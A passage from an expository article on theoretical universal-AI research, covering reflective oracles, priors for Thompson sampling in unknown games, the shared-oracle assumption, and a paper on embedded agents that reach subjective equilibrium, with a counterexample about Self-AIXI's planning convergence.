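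A 2001 argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seemed to rule this out. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same value, and small random changes to the rewards would almost always destroy such a tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle also determines how programs that may not halt are completed, so it influences the exact values of the actions and can make them equal.

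The result for unknown games places stricter conditions on the prior. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random, so the weights must sum to 1, and the proof requires an algorithm that can compute them to any accuracy. The usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) don't qualify because they sum to less than 1. Weights such as 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th program in a list of all programs would meet both conditions.

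All these results assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and two players with different ones could complete the same program differently. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for independent players. They tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural when one agent uses the oracle to predict both itself and its environment, and they show that Self-AIXI can have consistent beliefs about its own policy this way.

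### Putting the agent inside its own hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the same idea to joint priors, whose hypotheses it calls universes. As with joint AIXI, the class of lower semicomputable universes does not contain the agent's own behaviour. The paper offers two larger classes that include it.

In one of them, programs with a reflective oracle generate the universes. Any lower semicomputable prior is allowed, including weights based on program length, and different agents can have different priors. An agent that plans over an infinite future is also such a program, so the class includes universes with several of these agents in a computable world. The disadvantage is that the oracle fills in the missing probability arbitrarily. Even a program that never prints anything contributes predictions to the mixture, which depend on the oracle rather than the program's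 simplicity.

The other class uses a new oracle that reports whether a single mixture ρ gives the next bit b a probability greater than p after the history h. The definition is circular because ρ is a mixture over programs that can consult this same oracle. The paper proves that a consistent oracle exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives each program positive weight, though there may be more than one. Like Solomonoff's prior, ρ leaves missing probability unassigned. In every universe of the class, ρ's predictions for the entire future converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

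In exchange, all agents must share one prior, because the oracle answers queries about only one mixture. Before printing each bit, a program must also fix a limit on how many queries it will make. Exact planning could require infinitely many queries, so these agents plan a limited number of cycles ahead and allow a small error.

If the number of cycles grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero, the agents approach what the paper calls a subjective equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. This allows cooperation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which Nash equilibrium rules out.

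This can fail when the agent plans to a fixed depth, looking k cycles ahead and assuming that it will afterwards behave as its mixture predicts. The paper uses a dogmatic prior to construct a universal machine and a computable environment in which such an agent never approaches the best response to its own beliefs, even though its class contains the true universe. The counterexample also applies to Self-AIXI, which plans one cycle ahead, so it refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that only exotic classes would prevent Self-AIXI from converging to optimal planning.
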